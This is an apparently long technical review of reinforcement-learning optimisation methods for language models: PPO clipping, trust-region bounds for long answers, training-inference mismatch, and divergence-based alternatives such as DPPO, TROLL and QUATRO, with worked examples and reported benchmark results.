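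## Clipping as a substitute for the trust region, and the problem of long answers

Most developers who train language models by reinforcement learning rely on PPO's clipping, not on curvature, to keep the new policy close to the old one. Clipping takes almost no computation, but it puts no firm limit on how far the policy moves. When answers are long, the theorem behind trust regions guarantees an improvement only for extremely small updates.

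### The clipped objective, case by case

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted a method as reliable as TRPO that used only ordinary gradients. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability ratio of the token at position $t$, and $A_t$ its advantage. PPO maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

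The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest edge. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the band, the two terms are equal and the objective is the same surrogate that TRPO uses. Outside it, the effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 under the old policy and has an advantage of +1. The objective rises with the token's probability until the probability reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Above 0.36, the clipped term stays at 1.2 while the unclipped term keeps growing, so their minimum is constant and the token contributes no gradient. If updates for other tokens have instead pushed the probability down to 0.15, the ratio is 0.5. The minimum is then the unclipped 0.5 rather than the clipped 0.8, and the gradient pushes the probability back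 up.

With an old probability of 0.30, a clipping range of 0.2 and an advantage of −1, the gradient is zero once the new probability falls below 0.24. If the probability has risen to 0.60, the unclipped term is −2 and the clipped term is −1.2. The objective uses the smaller value, −2, so a gradient step lowers the probability.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
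|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

Taking the minimum therefore preserves the gradient of any token whose probability has moved the wrong way. It also ensures that the clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, which is why Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic estimate.

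### Why clipping does not enforce a limit

According to Schulman and colleagues, clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the band. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describe it in much the same way. This is weaker than enforcing a limit, because PPO checks each ratio before the step but doesn't check the result. TRPO measures the KL divergence after a proposed step and rejects the step if the divergence is too large.

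A token with a ratio of 1.19 still contributes its full gradient, so one large step can move the ratio to 1.5. The token's gradient is then zero, so it doesn't pull the ratio back. The ratio can also keep growing, because all tokens share the same parameters and the gradients of other tokens may push it further. Adam adds to this because its updates include part of the earlier gradients. PPO also computes ratios only for the tokens that the old policy sampled, not for the rest of the vocabulary.

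Clipping also has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every ratio is still 1, so only the learning rate and the optimiser limit that step.

A penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy does pull the policy back, and Schulman and colleagues compared this approach with clipping. In one version of the penalty, they doubled the coefficient after an update whose KL divergence was more than 1.5 times the target, and halved it if the divergence was below the target divided by 1.5. They tested each method on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

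| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clipping with a band from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping with a band from 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.76 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best target | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best coefficient | 0.72 |
| Clipping with a band from 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.70 |
| No limit | −0.39 |

Clipping scored highest, but only with a well-chosen clipping range. The score without any limit on the update was negative because of a single task, in which the policy became much worse than a random one. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so the experiment doesn't show that clipping is the better choice for a language model.

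### GRPO and its variants

PPO usually trains a value network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid the memory and computation this takes. GRPO instead estimates advantages by comparing the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt, but it keeps PPO's clipped objective.

The original GRPO run used a learned reward model, sampled 64 answers per question and added a reference penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. It raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH dataset from 46.8% to 51.7%. But it made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. Its stability therefore came from other settings, such as the low learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the large batches and the reference penalty.

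Several later methods change the clipping rule:

- DAPO (2025) raises the upper edge of the band, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens in good answers can gain probability faster.
- GSPO (2025) calculates one ratio for the whole answer and clips the answer as a unit.
- CISPO, which the developers of MiniMax-M1 introduced in 2025, caps the weight that the ratio gives to a token but keeps the token's gradient. A token with a ratio of 100 still affects the update, but with a smaller weight.

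### The ratio as a one-sample estimate

Clipping does have a mathematical connection to the trust region. Qi and colleagues write the total variation between the old and new next-token distributions as

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_a |\pi(a) - \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)| = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(a) - 1|\,\big].$$

PPO samples one token and checks whether $|\rho - 1|$ exceeds $\epsilon$, so it estimates an average over the whole vocabulary from a single draw. This may be good enough for a simple game with few possible actions. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely, and the estimate can be far too high or far too low. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens.

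| | Unlikely token | Likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence, all other tokens counted as one | 0.0095 nats | 0.18 nats |
| PPO with a band from 0.8 to 1.2 | Clips, if the advantage is positive | Does not clip |

The second change moves 19 times as much probability as the first and causes 19 times as much KL divergence, but PPO stops only the first. A KL divergence limit of 0.01 nats at that position, the value TRPO used for its average KL divergence, would stop only the second.

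PPO's clipping band is a fixed range of ratios, so how far a token's probability can move within it depends on where that probability started. A token with probability 0.0001 can rise by only 0.00002 before PPO clips the ratio, while a token that starts above 0.83 can never reach the upper edge, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

The likely token also shows how noisy an estimate from a single sample is. Suppose the 0.19 it loses is shared among the other tokens in proportion to their old probabilities, so that each has a ratio of 20. In 99% of draws, the sample is the likely token and the estimated total variation is 0.096, about half the true value. In the other 1%, the sample is another token and the estimate is 9.5, although total variation can't exceed 1. The estimates are correct on average, but no single one is close to the true value.

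Qi and colleagues tested whether strict clipping of unlikely tokens slows learning. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics and removed the clipping for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster. In the baseline run, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15.

Removing only one edge of the band gave results less favourable to DAPO's approach. Without the upper edge, outputs stayed varied but learning was hardly faster. Without the lower edge, the model learned much faster at first, but then its outputs lost their variety and the reward fell. Removing both edges for unlikely tokens worked best.

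### An improvement guarantee for finite answers

Even an exact measurement of total variation would leave the problem of length. Qi and colleagues derive a bound for undiscounted answers of at most $T$ tokens. Let $J$ be the expected reward, $\xi$ the largest absolute reward and $D$ the largest total variation in any state. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) \ge L' - 2\xi T(T-1) D^2, \qquad L' = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[R(y) \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big].$$

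The surrogate gain $L'$ adds up the effects of changing the policy at one position at a time. It leaves out the combined effects of changes at several positions, such as choosing a new method in line 2 and then carrying it out differently in line 10. The bound allows an error of up to $4\xi D^2$ for each of the $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of positions in an answer, and the penalty is the total over all pairs.

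With $\xi = 1$, $T = 1000$ and $D = 0.001$, the penalty is $2 \times 1000 \times 999 \times 0.000001$, or about 2. Rewards between −1 and 1 can't change by more than 2, and the surrogate gain is also at most $2\xi T D = 2$, so the bound can guarantee almost no improvement.

More generally, the penalty is $(T-1)D$ times the largest possible surrogate gain. $D$ must be well below $1/T$ to leave a useful margin, so an answer ten times as long needs a limit ten times as strict. In the earlier example, the likely token alone makes $D$ at least 0.19. For a thousand-token answer, a $D$ of 0.19 gives a penalty of about 72,000.

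Qi and colleagues also give a bound with a penalty of $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the expected total variation summed over the answer. They recommend it for long answers because the penalty doesn't grow with the square of the length. But the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi\bar D$, half the penalty, so the bound can limit the loss from an update but can't guarantee an improvement.

These bounds cover the worst case, so training may still work even when they guarantee nothing. The justification for using clipping on long answers then has to come from experiments.

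### Tighter bounds and the masking of whole answers

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound by measuring more carefully how far the text before each token has diverged. The classical argument lets the total variation of this earlier text grow by up to $\epsilon$ per token, where $\epsilon$ is now the largest total variation at any position. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, but by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the total variation of the earlier text grows at most with the square root of its length. This gives the Pinsker-Marginal bound. The Mixed bound instead uses the total variation between the policies' distributions over whole answers, which is the same at every position.

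The table shows their example, in which an answer has 4,096 tokens and the reward lies between 0 and 1. At each position, the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats and the total variation is at most 0.005. The total variation over whole answers is 0.05.

| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 839 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | $T^{3/2}$ | 24.7 |
| Mixed | $T$ | 4.1 |

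Li and colleagues report a 409-fold improvement by comparing 4.1 with a classical value of 1,677, which doesn't use the measured total variation. When both bounds use it, the improvement is about 205-fold. An error of up to 4.1 is still useless for a reward that can't exceed 1, although they call the new bounds non-vacuous. In this example, a total variation of 0.05 over whole answers means the expected reward can't change by more than 0.05. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they claim only that their method makes the traditional bounds less vacuous.

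All the new bounds depend on the largest divergence at any single position, which a limit on the average doesn't control. Li and colleagues therefore propose Trust Region Masking, which works as follows:

1. The sampling program stores the full next-token distribution at every position of each answer.
2. The training program calculates the current policy's distributions and the KL divergence at each position.
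3. If any position exceeds a threshold, the program discards the whole answer.
4. It adds up the gradients of the remaining answers and divides by the original number of answers, so a discarded answer counts as zero.

If storing the full distributions takes too much memory, the program can instead use half the squared log of each sampled token's ratio. This is again a one-sample estimate, but this version treats very large and very small ratios alike.

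Discarding a whole answer doesn't bring the two policies closer together, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Removing one token's gradient doesn't either, which is the argument for discarding the whole answer instead. The paper's main guarantee requires that no reachable context exceeds the threshold, so it doesn't apply when there is an answer to discard. In practice, masking removes the answers with the most erratic gradients. The share of answers that survives is a warning signal, and Li and colleagues recommend keeping it above 70%.

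Masking also discards long answers more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the program discards about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

The method was tested by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with a verifiable reward. Training stayed stable with masking at a threshold of 0.05 nats, and also with masking on an answer's average divergence at a threshold of 0.001. When the thresholds were doubled to 0.1 and 0.002, each rule failed on its own, but using both worked. The theory doesn't explain why training was stable at 0.05, which is 500 times the divergence in the numerical example.

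In the same set-up, PPO's clipping made training less stable than weighting tokens by their unclipped ratios. Li and colleagues attribute this to tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1, for which PPO keeps the whole gradient even if the large ratio is only a numerical error. This can't be the full explanation, because training without clipping keeps the same gradient.

### When sampling and training software disagree

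The probability ratios can contain numerical errors because two different programs calculate the probabilities. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the answers quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron or FSDP calculates the gradients. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines training-inference mismatch as the difference between the log-probabilities that the two engines assign to the same token under the same model weights.

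Part of the mismatch comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the two engines use different orders and often different precision. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because they send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks they use, and this can abruptly change the token's probability. Another source, listed in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that converting the generated text back into tokens may produce a different sequence. Passing the original token numbers to the training engine prevents this.

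*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the mismatch from the effect of the update by splitting the full ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}.$$

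Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the training engine gives it 0.03. Before any update, the update ratio is 1 and the mismatch ratio is 1.5. Many programs recalculate the old probabilities with the training engine and clip only the update ratio, so they don't detect the mismatch. A program that clips the full ratio may exclude the token before the policy has changed.

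If the mismatch alone causes a total variation of 0.001 in some state, the penalty in the bound for finite answers is already about 2 for a thousand-token answer, which uses up the whole trust region before the first update.

Some developers reduce the mismatch at its source. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run that used the same engine and weights for generation and training, calculated the logits in 32-bit precision, and trained with the same subnetworks that were chosen during inference. Only small numerical differences remained, but some answers still came from earlier versions of the policy because generation continued during training.

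Others correct the gradient. *QaRL* (2026) describes two methods that multiply it by the mismatch ratio. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, and masked importance sampling discards samples whose ratio is too large. The evidence for truncation is mixed. Qi and colleagues found in experiments that the same methods collapsed sooner with truncation than without it. They suspect that truncation mostly affects unlikely tokens, as clipping does.

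The same experiments tested which old policy to measure the trust region from. A PPO variant that clipped only the update ratio let the mismatch grow and then collapsed. Qi and colleagues' own method, which limits the divergence directly, also collapsed when they measured from the recalculated probabilities. They conclude that the trust region should be measured from the inference engine's probabilities. This also avoids the recalculation, which they put at about 25% of the training compute.

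### The case against clipping

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that clipping is rarely necessary when training language models on human preferences. PPO was designed for policies that start from random parameters, where a noisy gradient can be destructive. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so they expected its updates to be small and fairly stable.

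"Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs" reports experiments that trained Pythia and Llama models with about seven billion parameters on learned rewards for summaries and dialogue. On average, PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss in each batch. Turning clipping off did no harm, and also removing the probability ratio slightly improved the reward.

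In a broader comparison, the plain policy gradient beat PPO on every dataset. With Llama on dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the policy gradient's answers to the reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 32.0% for PPO's. The gap can't be attributed to clipping alone, because the two methods also calculated advantages differently. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, less than half the length of the policy gradient's answers, which suggests that the PPO baseline was working poorly.

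The short answers also limit how far the result applies. Answers averaged between 16 and 104 tokens, depending on the method. With 60 tokens and a total variation of 0.001, the penalty in the finite-answer bound is 0.007, about 280 times smaller than with 1,000 tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues also kept a reference penalty throughout and did not study over-optimisation.

Later experiments with verifiable rewards, including the Countdown runs described earlier, showed that training can fail without some limit on how far the policy changes. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Policy gradients without a trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates common for language models. CISPO was among the methods that failed.

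Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They blocked a token's gradient only if its answer had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although at most 0.5% of updates met the condition. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to stabilise it.

So Ahmadian and colleagues were probably right that large changes are rare, but a rare change can still ruin a run. The harmful updates were also the kind the two-token example predicts. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it starts above 0.5, so the rule does not affect unlikely tokens, which are the ones PPO clips most.

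None of these later experiments removed clipping while training on a learned reward, so they do not overturn the 2024 result for short answers. Clipping may not be enough for long reasoning answers. In larger tests by Qi and colleagues, GRPO with DAPO's wider clipping band collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts reasoning model.

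## Methods that limit the divergence directly

Three recent methods replace the clipping band with a limit on the divergence between the old and new policies. DPPO discards a token's gradient if the policy has already moved too far at that position. TROLL calculates the loss from a corrected distribution that stays within a KL limit. QUATRO finds the best policy within a KL limit for each prompt and trains the model towards it. In the papers' experiments, which were mostly on mathematics with verifiable rewards, all three trained more stably than clipped baselines. Unlike TRPO, none of them checks the divergence after a step and rejects the step if the policy moved too far, so the updated model can still exceed the limit.

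### DPPO: a mask based on divergence

Having shown why the probability ratio misleads, Qi and colleagues keep PPO's general design and replace its measure of distance. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), multiplies each token's gradient by

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_t > \delta \text{ and } A_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$D_t$ is the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions at position $t$, and $\delta$ is the threshold. As in PPO, the second condition allows any update that moves the token's probability back towards its old value.

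Unlike CAPO, which predicts how far a token's update will move the policy, DPPO measures how far earlier updates have moved it. Like clipping, DPPO therefore has almost no effect on the first update from a batch, when the two distributions differ only because of the software mismatch.

Calculating $D_t$ exactly would require the old probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. Qi and colleagues offer two estimates that need fewer probabilities. The binary estimate treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, so the total variation is the change in the sampled token's probability. The top-K estimate keeps the 20 most likely tokens, adds the sampled token if it is missing, and groups the rest together. Qi and colleagues chose 20 because vLLM, the inference engine, returns at most 20 log-probabilities per position.

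Grouping tokens can hide shifts in probability within a group but can't add any, so neither estimate exceeds the true divergence. In one run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the top-K estimate misses little.

Suppose that earlier updates from a batch have changed one next-token distribution as follows.

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Binary total variation, if sampled | Binary KL, if sampled |
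|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.129 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.83 | 0.25 | 0.127 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.04 | | | |

The top-K total variation is half the sum of the four changes, or 0.26, and the top-K KL divergence is 0.144 nats. Neither depends on which token the model sampled. With a threshold of 0.2 on total variation, the top-K version blocks every outward update at this position. The binary version also blocks the outward update if the model sampled A or B, but if it sampled C, the estimated total variation is 0.01 and the update goes through.

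The binary estimate still depends on a single sample, which Qi and colleagues criticize in PPO. The consequences are milder here because the model usually samples a likely token, and likely tokens account for most of the movement. The two versions performed about equally well in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, so Qi and colleagues recommend the simpler one.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that the binary total-variation rule is equivalent to a clipping band around a ratio of 1, with a half-width of $\delta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. A threshold of $\delta = 0.2$ is therefore looser than it looks. The ratio can rise to 21 for a token with an old probability of 0.01, and the band runs from 0.6 to 1.4 for a token with an old probability of 0.5.

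Because no probability exceeds 1, the half-width is always at least 0.2, the half-width of PPO's usual band. The rule still allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 in the earlier two-token example, because the probability changes by only 0.19. The KL version with a threshold of 0.05 is stricter with likely tokens. In that example, it blocks further decreases once the token's probability has fallen below about 0.92.

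### What made DPPO more stable

Qi and colleagues first tested DPPO on the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems on which unlimited policy gradients had collapsed. Each round used eight answers to each of 64 problems and made four updates. With thresholds of 0.15 for total variation or 0.05 for KL divergence, DPPO reached almost the full reward and kept the mismatch between training and sampling probabilities small. In the runs that collapsed, this mismatch kept growing.

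The same study traced the collapse to rare updates that lower the probability of likely tokens in bad answers. The share of these updates fluctuated with the reward, which supports this explanation. Qi and colleagues suspect that penalising likely tokens damages what the model has learned, but no experiment tests this. They also assumed, from earlier work, that updates on good answers are usually safe. Their experiment therefore shows that blocking the harmful updates on bad answers was enough to prevent collapse in this case, but not that all other updates are harmless.

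The larger tests used Qwen3 models trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five configurations. Four used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and one used an ordinary model with 8 billion. Scores on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose faster with DPPO than with GRPO and ended higher in every configuration. CISPO failed completely in one of them.

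One configuration added router replay, which makes the training engine use the subnetworks chosen during inference. DPPO without router replay outperformed the baselines that used it, and adding router replay improved DPPO further.

The advantage of DPPO's total-variation version probably comes from the unlikely tokens that it leaves free to change. These results don't fit the idea that DPPO is safer because it restrains likely tokens more. The total-variation version used a threshold of 0.2 in four of the five configurations, and GRPO used a band from 0.8 to 1.27. With those settings, and for the same old and new probabilities, GRPO would block every decrease in the probability of a bad answer's tokens that DPPO blocks, and many more.

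GRPO's outputs also became excessively random in all five configurations. Its lower clipping bound may contribute, because it stops training from suppressing unlikely tokens in bad answers. With a threshold of 0.2, DPPO never blocks a decrease in the probability of a token that started below 0.2.

DPPO performed similarly with thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 for total variation and from 0.05 to 0.15 for KL divergence, and it beat GRPO at every setting. It also outperformed clipping in most of the smaller tests, which covered a three-billion-parameter Llama model, two reasoning puzzles and Sudoku.

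### Objections to the mask

Yao and colleagues mainly object that the mask, like clipping, removes a gradient without pulling the policy back. A tiny change in the estimate can also switch the gradient from full strength to zero.

Their alternative, divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), subtracts a quadratic penalty from each token's term in the objective. This multiplies the token's gradient by a smooth factor:

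$$w_t = 1 - \mathrm{sign}\big(A_t(\rho_t - 1)\big)\, \frac{|\pi(y_t) - \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)|}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a token in a good answer had an old probability of 0.50 and $\delta$ is 0.2. The factor is 1 at the start, 0.5 when the probability reaches 0.60, and 0 at 0.70. At 0.80 it is −0.5, so the gradient reverses and lowers the probability. If the token has a probability of 0.60 but belongs to a bad answer, the factor is 1.5, so the probability falls back toward 0.50 faster.

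*Simple Policy Optimization* applies a similar penalty to the probability ratio. With a limit of 0.2 on the ratio, its factor is −494 when a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. With $\delta = 0.2$, DRPO's factor is 0.95 for the same change and always lies between −4 and 6. However, the gradient also contains the ratio, which is 100 in this example, so the bound covers only one part of the token's weight.

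Yao and colleagues report that DRPO made training more stable and efficient across model sizes, architectures and numerical precisions. In their ablations, ordinary KL or total-variation penalties could do worse, because their gradients again depend on the ratio. Weighting the penalty by the size of the advantage keeps the boundary fixed when the rewards are rescaled. It also gives tokens from a slightly better answer and a much better one the same target, the old probability plus $\delta$. With a learned reward, the slight difference may be a reward model error.

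A second objection concerns the direction test. DPPO assumes that moving the sampled token's probability away from its old value increases the divergence, but softmax changes every other probability too. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, calculate how the KL divergence changes as a gradient step begins to raise the probability of the sampled token $k$:

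$$\dot D = \big(\pi_k - \pi_{\mathrm{old},k}\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old},i} - \pi_i\big).$$

The first term has the same sign as $\rho - 1$, so DPPO's test uses only that term. The second term accounts for the rest of the vocabulary. If $\dot D$ is positive, the divergence increases with the token's probability.

In the distribution above, suppose token C came from a good answer. Its probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.06, so the first term is +0.01, and DPPO with the top-K estimate blocks the update. But the second term is −0.050, so the total is −0.040 and the update would reduce the divergence. Raising C takes probability from the other tokens, and softmax lowers B's logit more than A's. B had gained too much probability, so the step partly corrects the earlier change.

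Zhou and colleagues therefore block a token only if this calculation predicts a greater divergence. They report that the change improves training over the top-K version of DPPO. It doesn't change the binary KL version, for which the two tests are identical. The prediction considers only one token's gradient, while the actual update combines the gradients of the whole batch. Qi is a lead author of both follow-up papers, so neither is an independent replication of DPPO.

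### TROLL: projecting onto the trust region

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, take a different approach. They keep every token in the loss but calculate the loss from a distribution that respects the limit. If $\tilde\pi$ is the network's new next-token distribution, TROLL looks for the nearest distribution within a KL limit $\epsilon$ of the old one:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{q}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \tilde\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{old}}) \le \epsilon.$$

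The solution is a weighted average of the old and new log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\hat\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\eta \log \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a) + \log \tilde\pi(a)}{\eta + 1}\right).$$

The multiplier $\eta$ is the only unknown. At $\eta = 0$, the new distribution is unchanged, and a larger $\eta$ brings it closer to the old one. The program finds $\eta$ by repeatedly narrowing an interval, but skips this search for the great majority of tokens because their distributions are already within the limit.

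Suppose the old policy gave "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.5 each, the network now gives "yes" 0.9, and the limit is 0.05 nats. The KL divergence from the old distribution is 0.37 nats. Reducing it to the limit requires $\eta = 2.39$, which gives the old logits a weight of about 70% and the new ones about 30%. The logit of "yes" falls from 2.20 to 0.65, and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.66. The loss then uses a probability ratio of 1.31 instead of 1.8.

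Training through the projection requires the derivative of the projected distribution with respect to the network's output. This derivative has a direct part and an indirect part, because changing the output also changes $\eta$. Becker and colleagues obtain the indirect part by differentiating the equations that define the best $\eta$, which gives a closed-form expression and avoids differentiating through the search for $\eta$.

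In the two-token example, the resulting gradient is zero because the projected probability of "yes" stays at 0.66 however far the network moves beyond the limit. With more tokens, many distributions lie exactly on the limit, and the gradient can still shift probability between tokens along that boundary, using information that clipping discards.

The projection doesn't change the network, which in this example still gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. TROLL therefore adds a KL penalty that moves the network's output towards its projection. The next batch comes from the unprojected network, so the limit holds exactly for the distribution used in the loss but only approximately for the model.

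Storing the whole distribution for a Qwen3 model would take 151,936 numbers per position. TROLL keeps at most 64 of the most likely tokens, and fewer if they cover 99.999% of the probability. It always includes the sampled token and gives the discarded tokens a small default probability. In most runs, five to ten tokens per position were enough. The resulting error is about a hundredth of the KL limit, by the paper's estimate. Keeping at most 16 tokens made the updates worse, while allowing 256 used more computing resources without improving the results.

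### Gains from TROLL by model and task

The main experiments compared clipping and TROLL within several algorithms, using verifiable rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems from this dataset that each model solved.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 |
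| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 | 38.9 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 32.4 | 35.3 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 9.3 | 39.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 32.3 | 38.0 |

TROLL improved every combination and prevented the collapse that occurred when GSPO used clipping. Some gains were smaller on seven other mathematics benchmarks. TROLL raised Qwen3-8B's average on these from 54.1% to 55.1% with GRPO and by more than eight points with PPO, but lowered it from 54.9% to 54.6% with Dr. GRPO.

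On code generation, TROLL raised success by 7 to 18 percentage points across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with TROLL beat the 4-billion-parameter model trained with clipping. On grade-school mathematics, Llama models often needed many updates with clipping before they improved, but began to learn much sooner with TROLL. For Apertus, another open model family, clipping failed in some set-ups where TROLL worked.

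Becker and colleagues found that TROLL projected roughly as many tokens as clipping clipped, so its stability did not come simply from restraining more tokens. Tightening the KL limit slowed training but led to the same final result, while loosening it lowered success rates. TROLL also worked better than clipping with large batches, in which the old policy's answers become more outdated as updates proceed.

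The experiments mostly used a public training library's default settings, so a better-tuned clipping baseline might narrow the gap. They also didn't test mixture-of-experts models or models with more than 14 billion parameters.

### QUATRO: a KL limit for each prompt

DPPO and TROLL limit the change at each token. Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, instead limit the KL divergence over whole answers, separately for each prompt $x$:

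$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \delta.$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R(y)/\lambda}$. REBEL's target has the same form, but its developers fix the strength of the update in advance. QUATRO calculates $\lambda$ for each prompt by solving the dual problem, which replaces the search over policies with a search for one number. With rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$ for $N$ sampled answers, it minimises

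$$f(\lambda) = \lambda\left(\delta + \log \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N e^{R_i/\lambda}\right).$$

The target change in the log-probability of answer $i$ is then

$$a_i = \frac{R_i}{\lambda} - \log \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^N e^{R_j/\lambda}.$$

For a small limit $\delta$, $\lambda$ is approximately $s/\sqrt{2\delta}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards on the prompt. The table shows the exact solution for eight answers with rewards of 1 or 0 and a limit of 0.01 nats.

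| Right answers | Standard deviation | $\lambda$ | Target for a right answer | Target for a wrong answer | Probability of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 2.57 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12.5% to 17.4% |
| 2 of 8 | 0.43 | 3.21 | +0.22 | −0.09 | 25.0% to 31.3% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 3.52 | +0.13 | −0.15 | 50.0% to 57.1% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 2.06 | +0.05 | −0.44 | 87.5% to 91.9% |

All four targets in the table are exactly 0.01 nats from the old policy, so the policy is meant to move equally far on each prompt. Lee and colleagues describe the update as more conservative when the rewards vary more, because $\lambda$ is then larger, but a larger $\lambda$ reduces the change in log-probability for each unit of reward, not the distance to the target. To a first approximation, $a_i$ is GRPO's advantage multiplied by $\sqrt{2\delta}$.

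With a learned reward, this scaling can amplify noise. If a reward model gives eight answers almost the same score and the small differences are noise, QUATRO reduces $\lambda$ until those differences produce an update as large as the KL limit allows. GRPO also magnifies such differences by dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight scores are identical, every target is zero.

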